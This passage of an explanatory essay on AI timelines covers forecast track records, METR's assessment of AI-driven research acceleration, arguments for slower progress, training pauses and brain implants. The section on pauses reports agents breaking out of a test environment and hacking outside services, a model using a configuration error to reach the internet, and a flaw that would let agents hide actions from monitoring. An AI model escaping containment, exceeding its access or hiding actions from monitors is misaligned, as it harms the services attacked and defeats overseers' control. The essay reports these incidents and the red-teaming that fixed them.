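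The first forecast could come true decades before the last without contradicting it, because an AI that writes all of a company's software may still be a poor barrister. The date in the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, also leaves out people who expect no such AI this century. The experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that most of them would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Including the other 20% would make the median date later than 2050.

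*Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*, a Swedish news report published by Omni in November 2026, quotes Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, as very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months. He didn't say he thought this was more likely than not.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly models would improve at mathematics and programming. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, gave 2.3%. Two companies' models scored high enough for gold in July 2025.

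Cotra, who studies these trends for a living, also underestimated progress, over a shorter period. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would be less than 15. The next model, measured within weeks, reached about 12 hours, and in May METR reported a figure of at least 16.

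Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. He had seen reasonably good arguments that time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete, might reach eight hours by August 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he reported that progress had been only somewhat faster than before, with horizons doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024. For 2026, he expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated a speedup of about 2 for one company in October.

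*AI 2027* has been too slow in some predictions and too fast in others. Mowshowitz says the speed-up METR found came several months earlier than the scenario predicted. Naam says the scenario predicted that AI would by now complete tasks that take people months, over a hundred times longer than the tasks AI does reliably inside AI companies. Its authors have since revised their dates.

MacAskill and Moorhouse recorded that in February 2025 the median Metaculus forecast for a general AI system was mid-2030. By July 2026 the median was about two years later, although models had improved greatly in between. The forecasters may have decided that the robotics part of the test would take longest, which would fit Moravec's paradox.

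### Faster chips and AI that does AI research

METR says that AI agents are already several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete successfully. They look fewer things up and often write a program in one go that a person would build by trial and error. Faster chips will widen this lead. In February 2026 OpenAI released a small coding model that runs on Cerebras chips and writes more than 1,000 tokens a second. At that speed, 50,000 tokens of reasoning take 50 seconds instead of more than eight minutes.

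Speed doesn't help a model that can't solve a puzzle at all. Shrinking the human lead in judgement requires better models, and AI now does some of the work of building them. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems build ever better successors.

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR eleven weeks of access to its internal data, unreleased models and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was much less sure of that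 number.

The estimate warrants caution because it relies on Anthropic's index of test scores, which favours tasks that are easy to check, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR saw data that Imas and Garicano didn't, but Anthropic censored most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check which explanation is right.

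Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own work. In informal polls in October, they estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and one person's gain isn't the company's. Yet the two figures are compatible under Amdahl's law. If 55% of the work went 12 times faster and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go

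1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2.0 times faster.

In that case, even infinitely fast help with the same 55% of the work would raise the speed-up only to 2.2. For a much larger speed-up, AI would have to take over the remaining work, such as choosing which experiments to run, or shorten the wait for results.

There are signs that AI's share of AI research is growing. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, although Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Staff told METR that research still advances mainly with AI assisting people. At OpenAI, agents' success on longer research tasks rose sharply between March and October. By October, the median researcher there was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up 62% in a month. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents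 for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These choices were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that researchers find the agents useful.

METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, data or computing power to further progress over the next twelve months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the assessment. Mowshowitz goes further, writing that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

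### Reasons to expect slower progress

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks they learn too little about the physical world from text. A teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours because she already knows how objects move. LeCun wants to build systems that learn to predict what will happen around them.

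LeCun has also argued that mistakes accumulate. If each token has a small chance *e* of taking an answer off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays on course is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an average of one such mistake per 10,000 tokens, an answer of 50,000 tokens would stay on course less than 1% of the time. But this assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, and reasoning models often notice mistakes and go back. If the formula were right, horizons could hardly have grown as they have. LeCun's point about the physical world is stronger, but it applies to only one way of building AI. If his own approach succeeds, the human lead will shrink anyway.

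Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, argues that such systems remain unreliable because they handle situations unlike their training data badly. Progress on average doesn't answer him, since a firm can't leave an agent unsupervised if it fails unpredictably. OpenAI's success rates for two-to-eight-hour research tasks give him some support. Fitting METR's curve to them gives roughly these horizons:

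| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 minutes | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled in about five months, close to the pace of METR's chart, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. By this estimate, the agents became able to do longer tasks sometimes, but not much more reliable on short ones. The second row is rough because it extrapolates from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes.

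Naam reaches a similar number from OpenAI's data. After allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, he estimates that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of tasks that take about 16 minutes, and Google's complete 80% of those that take about nine. He calculates that extrapolations from general test scores overstate these lengths 33-fold and 41-fold. A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the forecasts by about 20 months, or five doublings at four months each. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October. If that continues, the delay will keep getting longer. But the 50% horizon seems to have nearly kept pace, so how far behind the agents are depends on how reliable they need to be for the job.

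Cost may also slow AI's progress. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that much recent progress came from letting models reason for longer, which customers pay for every time they use the model. At list prices, $2,400 of AI help a day comes to $600,000 over 250 working days, more than most employers pay an engineer. Prices for a given level of ability have fallen quickly, so the same help should cost less in a year, but researchers may then use more of it.

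Some early increases in training models to reason were cheap because that training was a small part of the budget. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a model's basic training and $1 million on training it to reason. Spending ten times as much on reasoning raises the total from $101 million to $110 million. The next tenfold increase raises it to $200 million, and the one after that to $1.1 billion. If each tenfold increase brings the same improvement, progress has to slow once training for reasoning makes up much of the budget, unless researchers find better methods. Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027.

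Power stations and chip factories also take years to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the computation in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Even if chips do 40% more work per unit of energy each year, power use has to more than triple annually to sustain that growth. If the largest run needed one gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor, its successors would need about 10 gigawatts after two years and 33 after three, roughly the United Kingdom's average electricity use. Developers can avoid some of this by training for longer or finding more efficient methods, and training efficiency has improved about threefold a year. So a power shortage probably wouldn't stop progress, but the present rate would be hard to sustain for the four years the slower extrapolation takes to reach a working year.

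### Pauses and pacing

People could also slow AI down on purpose. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, as Fortune (2026) reported. It kept its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on hold until 28 August. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again.

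That pause ended too, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, which OpenAI announced three weeks later. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its own systems. The agents found unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified this.

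The pauses probably made the systems safer, but they had little effect on the trend. OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models in November. Even if all progress there had stopped for both the two weeks and the 11 days, the 25 days lost would be about a fifth of the four months that one doubling takes. Halving the rate of progress would matter much more, since the horizon would then take 27 months instead of 14 to grow from 16 hours to one month.

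Some leaders of AI companies say they want a slower pace. In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to letting the evaluators in. Outsiders will learn more about how fast the company is moving, but the commitment doesn't slow it down. In October METR found that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as before.

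Amodei's other two proposals need competitors to agree, so the race in premise 3 is an obstacle to both. Even a company willing to slow down may not be able to tell whether its rivals have slowed too. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that in November OpenAI suggested a way to check, in which companies would publish their models' perplexity after the first stage of training. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely options, and better models have lower scores. If every company published its scores, each could see how fast the others were improving at this stage. But a company could still make large gains in later training, where models learn to reason and use tools, without changing its published score.

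### Speeding people up

People could perhaps keep up with machines by using brain implants. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, aims to speed up the exchange of information between people and computers, and ultimately to achieve a "symbiosis" with AI. This plan assumes that people think much faster than they can speak or type. If they do, an implant with enough electrodes could transmit their thoughts directly.

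Jiang argues that adding electrodes won't proportionally increase the rate of useful communication, because an implant can record far more than its owner means to say. Suppose a woman is using an implant to write an email, and the software detects that she is preparing both "regret" and "resent". Better electrodes would help it distinguish the two words more clearly, but she would still have to choose which to send. As recording improves, how fast she can choose and confirm becomes the limit, and people seem to make such choices at around ten bits a second whatever they are doing.

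Jiang suggests an evolutionary reason for this. Mammals' brains vary several thousandfold in volume, yet their main electrical rhythms have similar frequencies. One explanation is that the brain has to coordinate its timing with muscles, which work at much the same speed in all mammals. A brain that evolved to control a body would have had no use for intentions that ran thousands of times faster than the body could move. This is only suggestive, and Jiang accepts that people may have a faster inner stream of plans that nobody has yet measured, and that removing the work of moving would bring some gain.

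The gain is largest for people who can't speak or move. In 2023 Willett and colleagues reported an implant that let a woman with paralysis communicate at 62 words a minute by attempting to speak. That was more than three times the previous record for an implant, though well under half the speed of conversation. More electrodes should make such devices more accurate, and could give someone with a robotic arm a sense of touch and finer control of its grip.

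Sending information into the brain faces a similar difficulty, at least for physical skills. A pianist's skill depends partly on the size of her hands, the strength of her fingers and years of hearing her own mistakes. Copying her brain activity into another person's brain wouldn't give him her hands, and he would still have to practise. Stimulation might help him learn faster. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write facts or ideas into memory.

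That possibility matters more than typing speed for anyone supervising an AI system. An implant might save them about a second by letting them approve the system's plan without reaching for the mouse, but they would still have to read the plan.
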